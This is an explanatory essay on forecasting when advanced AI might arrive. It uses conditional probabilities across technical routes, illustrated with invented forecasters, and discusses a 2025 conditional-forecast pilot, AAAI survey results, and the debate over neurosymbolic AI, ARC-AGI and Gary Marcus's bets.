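A technical route is a family of methods by which developers might build advanced AI. On the present route, they train large neural networks on text and other data, improve them with reinforcement learning, and keep increasing the computing power. A person's estimate of when AGI will arrive depends on whether she thinks these methods are enough and, if not, how soon she thinks something else would work. Someone who thinks today's AI systems learn too poorly on the job to become AGI may still expect AGI by 2035 if she also thinks researchers will soon find a better way for AI to learn.

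### Adding up the routes

Let A be the arrival of advanced AI by the end of 2035, and let R₁ to Rₙ be assumptions about which route works, chosen so that exactly one of them is true. If A happens, it happens together with exactly one of the assumptions, so P(A) is the sum of the probabilities P(A and Rᵢ). Each of these equals P(Rᵢ) × P(A | Rᵢ), which gives:

P(A) = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) × P(A | Rᵢ)

This formula combines two conditional forecasts, one assuming that present methods suffice and one assuming that they don't, into an ordinary probability. The table applies it to two invented forecasters, Leila and Marek, who disagree only about how likely present methods are to suffice.

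| | Leila | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 60% | 30% |
| Arrival by 2035 if they do | 90% | 90% |
| Arrival by 2035 if they don't | 20% | 20% |
| Arrival by 2035 | 62% | 41% |
| Arrival by 2035 after a new route raises the 20% to 40% | 70% | 55% |

Leila gives present methods a 60% chance of being enough. She puts the probability of reaching the milestone by 2035 at 90% if they are and 20% if they aren't, for a total of 62% (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20). If a promising new route raises that 20% to 40%, her total rises by 8 points, which is the 20-point increase multiplied by her 40% probability that present methods fall short. Marek puts that probability at 70%, so the same increase adds 14 points to his total. The news therefore changes the estimate more for people who doubt present methods. It moves Marek's median date from after 2035 to before it, while Leila's was already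 before 2035.

This calculation keeps the 90% fixed, which may be wrong. Present methods might be sufficient but slow, and a new route could succeed first. If the news also raised the 90% to 95%, Leila's estimate would rise another 3 points and Marek's another 1.5.

A forecaster can add the probabilities of different technical routes only if the outcomes don't overlap. If she gives one route a 60% chance of producing advanced AI by 2035 and another route 50%, she can't add them to get 110%, because that counts twice the futures in which both succeed. She can avoid this by estimating how likely each route is to succeed first.

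### How routes help and hinder one another

Routes aren't like separate lottery tickets, because many of the things that would help or harm one would do the same to others. Most need fast chips, and many depend on the same investors. Suppose there is a 60% chance that chips and money stay plentiful until 2035. Each of five routes has a 45% chance of success by then if they do, and 5% if they don't, so each has a 29% chance overall. Someone who treated the five as independent would put the chance of at least one success at 1 − 0.71⁵, or 82%. The correct figure is:

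0.60 × (1 − 0.55⁵) + 0.40 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 66%

It is lower because a shortage would probably stop all five at once. In Leila's calculation, bad news about chips should similarly lower both the 90% and the 20%.

The routes are also linked because AI systems built with present methods already write code and run experiments, and researchers on any route can use them. Marek might raise his 20% when language models improve, even if he still thinks they alone will never be enough. This help from AI also makes the categories less clear. If a language model invents the method that replaces language models, Leila might say that present methods sufficed and Marek that they didn't. They could agree about everything that will happen and still give different answers. The total is unaffected as long as each of them puts that future in only one category.

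Ideas also spread between routes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on vision in cats inspired the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition. Neuroscience funded to copy the brain could similarly improve ordinary neural networks.

Routes also compete for researchers, money and equipment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) observes that AI research increasingly depends on specialised hardware, and that more researchers now work at companies, where that hardware is easier to get. Chips that suit neural networks may not suit other routes. For example, Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* notes that neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic, might need new chip designs to run efficiently.

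According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. The size of the delay is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the industry had invested elsewhere. Investment in language models has also paid for chips and coding tools that researchers pursuing other routes now use.

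Good news about a new route could even lower someone's estimate, because routes compete for people and chips. If the new route raised the 20% to 40% but drew away enough of both to cut the 90% to 75%, Leila's total would drop from 62% to 61%, while Marek's would rise from 41% to about 51%.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

To apply the formula, an interviewer asks an expert how likely the condition is to hold, how likely arrival is with and without it, and how likely arrival is overall. The overall probability is a check on the other three. In an example from *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an expert first puts an event at 10%, then considers a related development and gives the other three probabilities, which together imply 13%.

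The mismatch can be larger. An expert might say 50% for arrival by 2035 and then give Leila's 60%, 90% and 20%. The case in which present methods suffice contributes 54% (60% of 90%), so her 50% would be too low even if no other route could work. Molly treats such inconsistencies as information, since a condition that changes someone's mind about the outcome must be relevant to it. That is reasonable. But the expert may also have misread a question, or splitting the event into parts may have inflated her total, and probably only a conversation with her would show which.

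McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts about AI risk and, for each event an expert named, asked for a new forecast assuming that event happened. They later wrote that they should also have asked how likely each event was. An interviewer can't do the check without that probability.

The condition itself also needs a clear definition. "Present methods suffice" is hard to test, because a failure by 2035 might mean only that they need more time. An organiser could instead use an event that people can observe sooner, such as an AI system completing a month-long research project. To compare possible conditions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome she would expect each answer to remove:

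V = [H(P(A)) − Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) × H(P(A | Rᵢ))] / H(P(A))

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when the probability is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Learning whether present methods suffice would remove about 40% of Leila's uncertainty about 2035 and 34% of Marek's. Real questions are far less informative. The most informative one in the study, about AI causing large-scale deaths, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

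Sarma and colleagues want organisers to build forecasts around conditional questions because an official can't tell from a single forecast of 20% whether a particular policy would change it. However, a conditional forecast isn't necessarily an estimate of a policy's effect. Arrival might be more likely in futures where a government funds a new route, partly because governments tend to fund routes that already look promising. To estimate the funding's effect, the organiser has to ask the expert to hold the route's promise fixed.

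### The 2025 pilot

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for conditional forecasts about AI speeding up its own development. Five of the experts had a degree in AI or computer science or had done machine-learning research, and all had some experience forecasting AI trends.

Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018. This would be at least three times the earlier pace. The organisers compared AI systems by imagining a panel of experts judging their relative economic value, because no single test works for systems of very different ability.

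| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, with no condition | 20% | 8% |
| Acceleration, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition raised the superforecasters' figure from 8% to 18%, but the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%. A single forecaster who gave the superforecasters' two answers could put the probability of the condition at no more than 8/18, or 44%. The experts' answers are harder to interpret, because a forecaster who gave them might think success at month-long projects is weak evidence of acceleration, or might already be almost sure that AI will succeed at them. If she gave the condition a 95% chance, her forecast if AI failed would be 10.5%, about half her original estimate.

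METR concludes that seeing whether AI becomes competitive on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap does shrink from 12 points to 2.5 if AI succeeds, but it could widen if AI fails. For example, one person might give the experts' medians and a 50% chance of the condition, while another gives the superforecasters' medians and a 40% chance. If AI failed, the formula would put the first person's forecast at 19.5% and the second's at about 1%. This is only an illustration, because group medians don't have to follow the formula, but it shows why organisers should report both the probability of the condition and the forecast if it isn't met.

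The participants agreed that they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, because many already expected this by 2027. They disagreed more about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts among the participants thought acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

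The pilot had 18 participants, so a few changed answers could move these medians a lot, and METR says that some participants seem to have interpreted the concepts differently. The pilot is therefore more useful as a trial of the method than as a forecast. Its question about month-long projects is well suited to estimating timelines, because AI that could do such work would help researchers on every route.

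### What researchers think of present methods

Leila's 60% would be unusual among the AI researchers who answered AAAI's survey for its March 2025 report. In the result journalists quote most, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

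Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports this as 76% of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore describe only the people who chose the questions on AGI, who may have stronger views on it than their colleagues.

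The survey also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, AI would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less. The question was in the section on reasoning, which roughly 260 people answered, most of whom said the topic was relevant to their own research.

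A percentage of symbolic techniques is hard to interpret. One respondent might have taken 50% to mean half of a system's components, and another might have taken it to mean half of the steps in an argument. When the same section asked what a process must have to count as reasoning, only 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver. Many respondents evidently thought human-level reasoning would need a lot of symbolic AI, but not that all reasoning is formal. Their answers show that they expected symbolic methods to contribute, though the 50% figure shouldn't be taken literally.

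Some reports changed the main question, which was about scaling up current approaches. Scientific American wrote that AAAI had asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough for AGI, and that the vast majority said no. But a new kind of neural network that learned from experience as quickly as a person would not be a scaled-up version of current approaches, so someone could expect AGI from such a system and still belong to the 76%.

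The answers also provide very little information about dates. In the formula, they concern the probability that present methods suffice, not how soon another route would work. Two respondents might both call success by scaling unlikely, meaning a 15% chance, and both give arrival by 2035 a 90% chance if scaling suffices. If it doesn't, one gives arrival by 2035 a 50% chance because she expects a new method soon, and the other gives it 5%. Their overall probabilities of arrival by 2035 are then 56% and about 18%.

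| | Expects a new method soon | Expects a long search |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 15% | 15% |
| Arrival by 2035 if it does | 90% | 90% |
| Arrival by 2035 if it doesn't | 50% | 5% |
| Arrival by 2035 | 56% | 18% |

The two would give the same answer in the survey, but their totals differ by 38 percentage points. The 76% is also a share of people, so it doesn't mean that scaling has a 24% chance of success.

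Developers change how models learn as well as scaling them up, and respondents may have disagreed about which changes count as current approaches. AAAI's own chapter on reasoning lists "large reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, among the research efforts to make AI's reasoning more dependable. A respondent who considered these models a new approach could have doubted scaling while expecting them to succeed.

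The survey also predates AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics and METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Those results should raise the probability that present methods are enough to automate AI research. They are weaker evidence that these methods are enough for physical work or for learning a job over several months.

### World models, robots and brain emulation

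A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. A robot with a good one could simulate several ways of lifting a glass before touching it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that AI needs such models and that predicting text won't provide them.

AAAI's chapter on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) makes the related argument that text leaves out much of the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and that watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. It adds that a system that acts can test and revise its beliefs about cause and effect. Among the 31% of respondents who answered this section, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, and 20% considered robotics essential to research on embodied AI. The chapter warns that these respondents were self-selected.

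If AI had to learn mainly from physical robots, progress would be slow, because a robot can't practise faster than real time. Developers could avoid much of this delay by training in accurate simulations, but the chapter leaves open whether simulations can be accurate enough. The route therefore matters more for HLMI than for SAR. It is also closely linked to present methods. Developers can train world models on the same chips, with many of the same techniques, so a chip shortage would delay both.

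Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Nobody would need to understand intelligence to reproduce it this way, but the scale is daunting. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't fully show how each neuron behaves or how its connections change with experience.

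Researchers have disagreed strongly about brain emulation. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of the AGI conference group included it, but none of the most-cited AI authors did. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters judged that learning the answer to a forecasting platform's question about brain emulation would reduce their uncertainty about human extinction from AI by only 0.23%. They may have thought that emulation was very unlikely or that it would make little difference to the risk. This result doesn't directly concern timelines.

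Emulation could still matter to a timeline that extends to 2100. If every other route failed, copying the brain would remain possible in principle, which is a reason not to put the chance of eventual arrival at zero. But emulation would not affect the date if another kind of advanced AI came first and then helped scientists scan brains.

Marek could split his original 41% for 2035 among these routes by asking which would succeed first if present methods fell short.

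| Assumption | Probability | Arrival by 2035 if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 30% | 90% | 27 points |
| World models are the first alternative to work | 25% | 30% | 7.5 points |
| Neurosymbolic AI is the first alternative to work | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Brain emulation is the first alternative to work | 2% | 0% | 0 points |
| An unknown route works first, or nothing ever does | 28% | 7% | 2 points |

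The last row matters because people tend to overlook possibilities that a list doesn't name. Marek can also use the table to judge news about a particular route. A result that raised the 30% for world models to 50% would add 5 points to his total for 2035. A much better brain scanner might raise his probability for 2100, but it would add nothing for 2035 unless it also made him think somebody could finish an emulation by then.

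## Neurosymbolic AI as a route, and its effect on estimates

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to symbols such as equations or lines of code. Marek, the invented forecaster who doubts that present methods are enough for advanced AI, gave it a 15% chance of being the first alternative to work. But some researchers say that AI companies already sell neurosymbolic systems, which would make it a present method rather than an alternative. Marek's estimate therefore depends partly on which systems he counts as neurosymbolic.

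### Ways of joining the two parts

Early AI researchers favoured symbolic AI. Its rules are exact and people can follow its reasoning, but somebody has to write the rules, and many human concepts are too messy to fit them. Neural networks overtook it in the early 2010s because they learn from data, though they can produce false information and often do badly on problems unlike those in their training. In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz listed six ways of combining the two. Most of the examples below come from *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

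| Type | How the parts are joined | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary neural network takes in symbols, such as words, and produces symbols | A language model |
| 2 | A symbolic program is in charge and asks a network for advice | AlphaGo, which searches through moves in the board game Go and uses networks to pick promising ones |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program work side by side | NS-VQA, in which a network identifies the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them |
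| 4 | Developers use symbolic rules to train a network | A network trained on computer-generated equations and their solutions |
| 5 | Rules become part of the error that training reduces | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network contains an engine capable of full symbolic reasoning | None, according to Kautz |

*Neurosymbolic AI* (Garcez and Lamb, 2020) notes that some people would call it a stretch to count the first type, standard deep learning, as neurosymbolic. Researchers have since proposed several other classifications, but none is generally accepted.

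Type 5 has to solve a technical problem. A network learns through many small adjustments, but a rule that is simply true or false doesn't show which small adjustment would help. Logic Tensor Networks therefore give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose a network looking at a photograph gives "this is a cat" the value c = 0.9 and "this is an animal" the value a = 0.3. One common formula for the truth of the rule "if it is a cat, it is an animal" is:

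1 − c + c × a

Training adjusts the network to bring the result, here 0.37, closer to 1. Either raising a or lowering c would do this, so the network could satisfy the rule by failing to recognise cats. Belle and Marcus (2026) warn in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that networks may not obey such rules after training, and may learn something other than what their developers intended.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

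AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, proves geometry theorems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part is a deduction engine, a conventional program that keeps a list of facts about a diagram and applies fixed rules of geometry until it can derive no new facts. The other is a language model that suggests additions to the diagram. A very easy theorem shows how the two parts work together: if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too.

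1. The engine applies its rules to the triangle but doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests a new point D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine adds the fact that BD equals DC. The triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three sides of one match those of the other.
4. Triangles with matching sides have matching angles, so the angles at B and C are equal and the proof is complete.

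If the new point hadn't helped, the model would have generated another. An unhelpful point wastes time but can't put an error into the proof, because the engine adds only facts that follow from its rules.

There were too few human-written proofs in a suitable format to train the model, so the developers generated about 100 million artificial ones. They drew random diagrams, had the engine derive every fact it could, and traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram that its proof needed. About 9 million of the proofs used a point that the theorem didn't mention, and the model learned from these which points are useful to add.

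On a test of 30 Olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry solved 25, while its symbolic engine alone solved 14. The system is hard to place in Kautz's list because the engine calls on a neural network (type 2) that learned from symbolically generated data (type 4).

AlphaProof, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the same idea to other branches of mathematics. Its language model writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a small program check every step. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry scored 28 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

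A checker is particularly useful for long proofs. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a proof of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of being correct (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a proof of 10,000 steps has almost none. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, the model needs only about 10,010 attempts to complete 10,000 correct steps. But the checker can't help if the model never produces the right step.

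### The case that AI needs hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for neurosymbolic hybrids for 25 years. Belle and Marcus point out that a neural network produces probabilities, so it may break a rule that must always hold. Developers also have no easy way to add an expert's knowledge to it. A network may fail when a familiar problem changes slightly, whereas a logical rule that holds for every x also works on a new x. They consider hybrids "likely necessary for progress" but not sufficient.

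Some experiments support the neurosymbolic approach. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a Tufts University study of robots solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack one piece at a time. A system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which it had not practised, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems never did. The system with the planner also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

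Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, found that a hybrid system had a similar advantage in how much data it needed. According to Scientific American, a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another. Mao's hybrid needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

In both cases the researchers knew beforehand that the task had a clear logical structure, and chose a symbolic component to suit it. Marcus accepts that the robot system was purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs. The results are good evidence that hybrids learn some tasks more efficiently, but not that advanced AI is impossible without them.

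Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, makes a different argument, which starts from his view of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. He thinks a person who meets an unfamiliar problem puts together a small mental program to solve it. AI should do the same, in his view, by searching through possible programs, with a neural network to guide the search, and running each candidate on the known examples to see whether it works. If a program consists of six operations chosen from 50, there are 50⁶ possibilities, or about 16 billion. A network that narrowed each choice to five operations would leave 5⁶, or 15,625.

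Garcez and Lamb are interested in connecting the neural and symbolic parts more closely. In some of the systems they discuss, researchers translate symbolic knowledge into a network's initial structure and weights, occasionally with a guarantee of correctness. They also recommend more research on type 6, which is true symbolic reasoning inside a network. An assistant that sends its arithmetic to a calculator would not qualify as type 6.

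### The case against

In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that since the 1950s researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into AI systems, and that search and learning, general methods that use more computing power, had repeatedly overtaken those systems. In 2025 he told Nature that the lesson still holds, and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

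Cyc, a project that began in 1984, is a good example of what worries Sutton. Its staff tried to write down common sense as logical statements, such as that people love their children, and it now has more than 25 million such statements. Researchers have used it in AI projects, but it did not lead to general intelligence. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who is happy to use symbols where they help, thinks turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea", partly because everyday rules have so many exceptions.

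The bitter lesson is a weaker argument against AlphaProof, because Lean's rules of logic apply to any theorem and the network learns from practice. Searching through legal moves or valid proof steps is symbolic, but search is also one of the methods Sutton recommends. Stockfish, the best chess program, still combines a network with such a search. But Lean users rely heavily on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. Sutton's argument suggests that AI will eventually depend less on such libraries or write its own.

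Sutton also criticised language models in 2025, for learning from what people have written instead of from their own experience. Someone who accepts his whole position should doubt that present methods suffice and give little weight to hand-built hybrids. In Marek's table, that means moving probability to the last row, which is for unknown routes.

Connecting the two parts can also go wrong. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, who founded Cyc, asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Even a perfect logical engine would not have fixed this error, because it would have reasoned correctly from the wrong translation.

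Critics of hybrids got their best evidence up to then from the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025. Language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, by writing proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. They used neither Lean nor a geometry engine. A year earlier, Google's specialised hybrids had scored 28 with more time and human translators. Hybrids were evidently not necessary to solve problems at this level. The companies may still have used proof checkers or other symbolic software to produce training data, which would make their models examples of Kautz's type 4.

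### ARC-AGI, 2024 to 2026

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Making models larger helped very little at first, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% on the first version. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt reached 50% on a public set of puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. This method was close to the guided search that Chollet had recommended.

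Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI didn't describe a separate program search. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. He was right that scaling up the older models wouldn't be enough, but the missing ability came from a new kind of training, not an explicit symbolic component.

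Later versions followed the same pattern. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, in March 2026 people could solve all of the games, while leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November as 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

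Comparing these two scores helps separate a model's ability from the software around it. With the standard setup, the best OpenAI score rose by about 70 points in eight months, and changing the setup added another 30. Better models therefore account for most of the improvement. The comparison is only a rough guide, because an adapted setup needn't be symbolic and scores can't rise above 100%.

### Proofs and programs from general models

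In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased general model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, based on OpenAI's figure of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. The cost suggests that a general model can now do this kind of work without an enormous special-purpose search.

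The relevance of a Lean certificate to the debate about hybrids depends on when the model used Lean. If the model used it while looking for the proof, as AlphaProof does, the checker may have been essential to finding it. If the model found the proof first and translated it into Lean afterwards, the certificate makes the result trustworthy but provides little evidence about how the model reasoned. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed which of these happened. He thought the system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial data, with no value outside mathematics.

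Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the November proof of the hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, Lean and mathlib. The proof is 250,000 pages long, so people could hardly have checked it without a computer. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

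The comparison with Deep Blue seems too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. Marcus's point about checking is stronger, because Lean can confirm a theorem but no equivalent exists for a business plan or a diagnosis. AI research falls in between, since an experiment can show that a training method works, but it uses computing power and the result may be noisy.

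Many models also write and run ordinary programs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. Knuth called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction" and expected to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude tested its ideas by writing small programs, so its method was partly symbolic. But nobody had built a symbolic engine for the problem, and Claude chose which programs to write.

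In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus makes the broader claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. His evidence is leaked source code that includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he describes as classical symbolic AI. The leak can't establish his claim, because almost any program contains many if–then rules, and the number of rules doesn't show how much they contribute. Testing this would require running the same model with and without the component, and then running the same component with an older model.

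### How Marcus's forecasts stand

Marcus has made more checkable forecasts than most people in this debate. After Elon Musk said that AGI would probably exist by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). The outcome is still open. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus also challenged Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The prediction failed, so Marcus would probably have won.

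Marcus did worse at predicting how the AI business would fare. In July 2024, he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out". Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. Marcus could reply that their products succeeded by becoming neurosymbolic, but his forecast didn't include that exception.

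In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, his prediction for that year looks safe, but the one for 2027 is much riskier, given the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027.

Marcus's most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of at least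 eight successes is above 20/22, or 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so readers can infer from the odds that Brundage was confident, but not how confident Marcus was. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

That forecast probably looks too favourable to Marcus now. AI's progress in writing Lean makes the proof task look achievable, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are encouraging for the video-game task. But Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. If the judges decided that AI could write neither a Pulitzer-standard book nor an Oscar-standard screenplay, AI would have to succeed at all the other tasks, including a Nobel-standard discovery with little or no human help.

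None of these bets tests whether hybrids are necessary. Brundage could win with a language model that constantly runs code, and Marcus could call that model neurosymbolic. The programmer Victor Taelin came closer to testing a symbolic route when he offered to bet up to $100,000 that HOC, a company that worked on symbolic program search, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast as false.

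### Which systems count

Whether recent progress supports hybrids depends largely on the definition. The table runs from the loosest one to the strictest.

| What counts as neurosymbolic | Example | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| A network that takes in and produces symbols | Any language model | Everywhere |
| A network that uses symbolic software | A language model that runs code or checks proofs in Lean | Common in commercial products |
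| A network and a logical engine that search for an answer together | AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof | Mostly mathematics |
| A network with symbolic structure built in | Logic Tensor Networks | Mostly research |

Marcus uses the second definition when he counts Claude Code and OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run programs, as neurosymbolic. Kautz now seems close to this definition too. The University of Virginia web page for his work, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the aim as giving language models "the ability to use formal reasoning tools". By this definition, AI companies adopted the route years ago. Belle and Marcus say in a footnote that it is debatable whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a logical solver.

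Under a loose definition of neurosymbolic AI, the claim that AI needs hybrids is almost impossible to refute, because computers run on code and a useful AI system will nearly always involve some symbolic software. Sutton could accept that a language model should have a calculator and still think it a mistake to build human theories of reasoning into the model. According to a summary of a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that the major companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while publicly maintaining that scaling will be enough. Both parts of his claim may be true if the companies regard a code interpreter as a tool and Marcus regards it as part of the AI.

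Under the strict definition, there is much less evidence for hybrids. It consists mainly of efficient systems for narrow tasks, such as Mao's and the Tufts robot. The language models that won gold at the Olympiad and those that solved ARC-AGI-2 had no known symbolic engine inside them. Companies disclose little about how they build their models, so some models may have more built-in structure than outsiders know.

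### Three effects on an estimate

Marek gave a 41% chance of advanced AI by 2035. Of this, 27 percentage points came from present methods and 4.5 from neurosymbolic AI. Learning more about hybrids could raise his estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

| What Marek concludes | Change to his table | Arrival by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 41% |
| Advanced AI needs a built-in hybrid that nobody has yet | 15 points of probability move from "present methods suffice" to the neurosymbolic row | 32% |
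| A built-in hybrid is much closer to working than he thought | The chance of arrival by 2035 in the neurosymbolic row rises from 30% to 60% | 45% |
| Present systems already are neurosymbolic | 10 points move from the neurosymbolic row to "present methods suffice" | 41% |

Marek gives advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if present methods suffice, but only 30% if a new kind of hybrid has to come first. Moving 15 percentage points of probability from the first case to the second therefore lowers his overall estimate by 9 points. Readers convinced by Marcus's criticism of language models should normally expect advanced AI later, even if they are enthusiastic about hybrids.

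An extra alternative makes the estimated arrival of AI earlier. The effect is small in Marek's case because he gives a hybrid only a 15% chance of being the first alternative to work, so doubling its chance of success by 2035 adds 4.5 percentage points to his estimate. The same change would add 15 points for someone who gave a hybrid a 50% chance of being first.

**If current systems have absorbed the route, little changes.** In the last row, Marek has learned only how a word is used, so his total should stay the same. If he moved 10 points into the row for present methods and still applied the 90% to the whole row, his total would wrongly rise to 47%, because the probability he moved had only a 30% chance of arrival by 2035. The combined row should therefore have a chance of (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30) / 0.40, or 75%.

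People who extend trends can make a similar mistake. METR measures the time horizons of AI systems that can run code, so its trend already includes the benefit of doing so. A forecaster who shortened the doubling time from four months to 3.5 because models now use symbolic tools would count the same improvement twice, and would bring the mid-2029 date for a 2,000-hour horizon forward by nearly five months. She might even have reason to expect slower growth, since the gain from first connecting a model to a code interpreter or a proof checker can't be repeated.

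The third effect seems the most likely for AI research and mathematics, where models already use code and Lean and their results have improved quickly. The first effect deserves more weight for HLMI, because robots and learning on the job remain weak and software tools have helped less with either. There is little sign yet of the second effect, which would require a built-in hybrid to beat the best general models on a wide range of tasks.

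### Forecasts conditional on this route

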